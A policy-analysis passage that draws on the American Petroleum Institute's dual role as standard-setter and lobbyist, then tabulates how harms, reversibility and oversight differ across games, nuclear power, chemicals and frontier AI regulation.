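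The oil industry shows why the body that writes safety standards should not also lobby for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both. Industry representatives told the commission that the group's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could already meet. The government copied many of these standards into its own rules. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, though many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission therefore wanted any new safety institute to be separate from the lobby, and to supplement a public regulator instead of replacing it.

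| | Games | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the child who plays | Workers and people living near the plant | Workers and people living near the plant | Users, and people who never used the model |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Usually; the board can correct a label | Not deaths or long-lasting contamination | Not deaths; companies can clean up some pollution | Often for a bad answer; not for deaths or copied model files |
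| Who can refuse the product | Parents, shops and console makers | The NRC, which can close a plant | Customers and regulators, but not the neighbours | Customers and cloud providers, but not bystanders; governments in some cases |
| Who stands behind the industry's body | Console makers and shops; the law in Britain | The NRC and the industry's insurer | Nobody for the programme's own codes; regulators enforce separate pollution laws | Nobody yet for the planned American standards authority |
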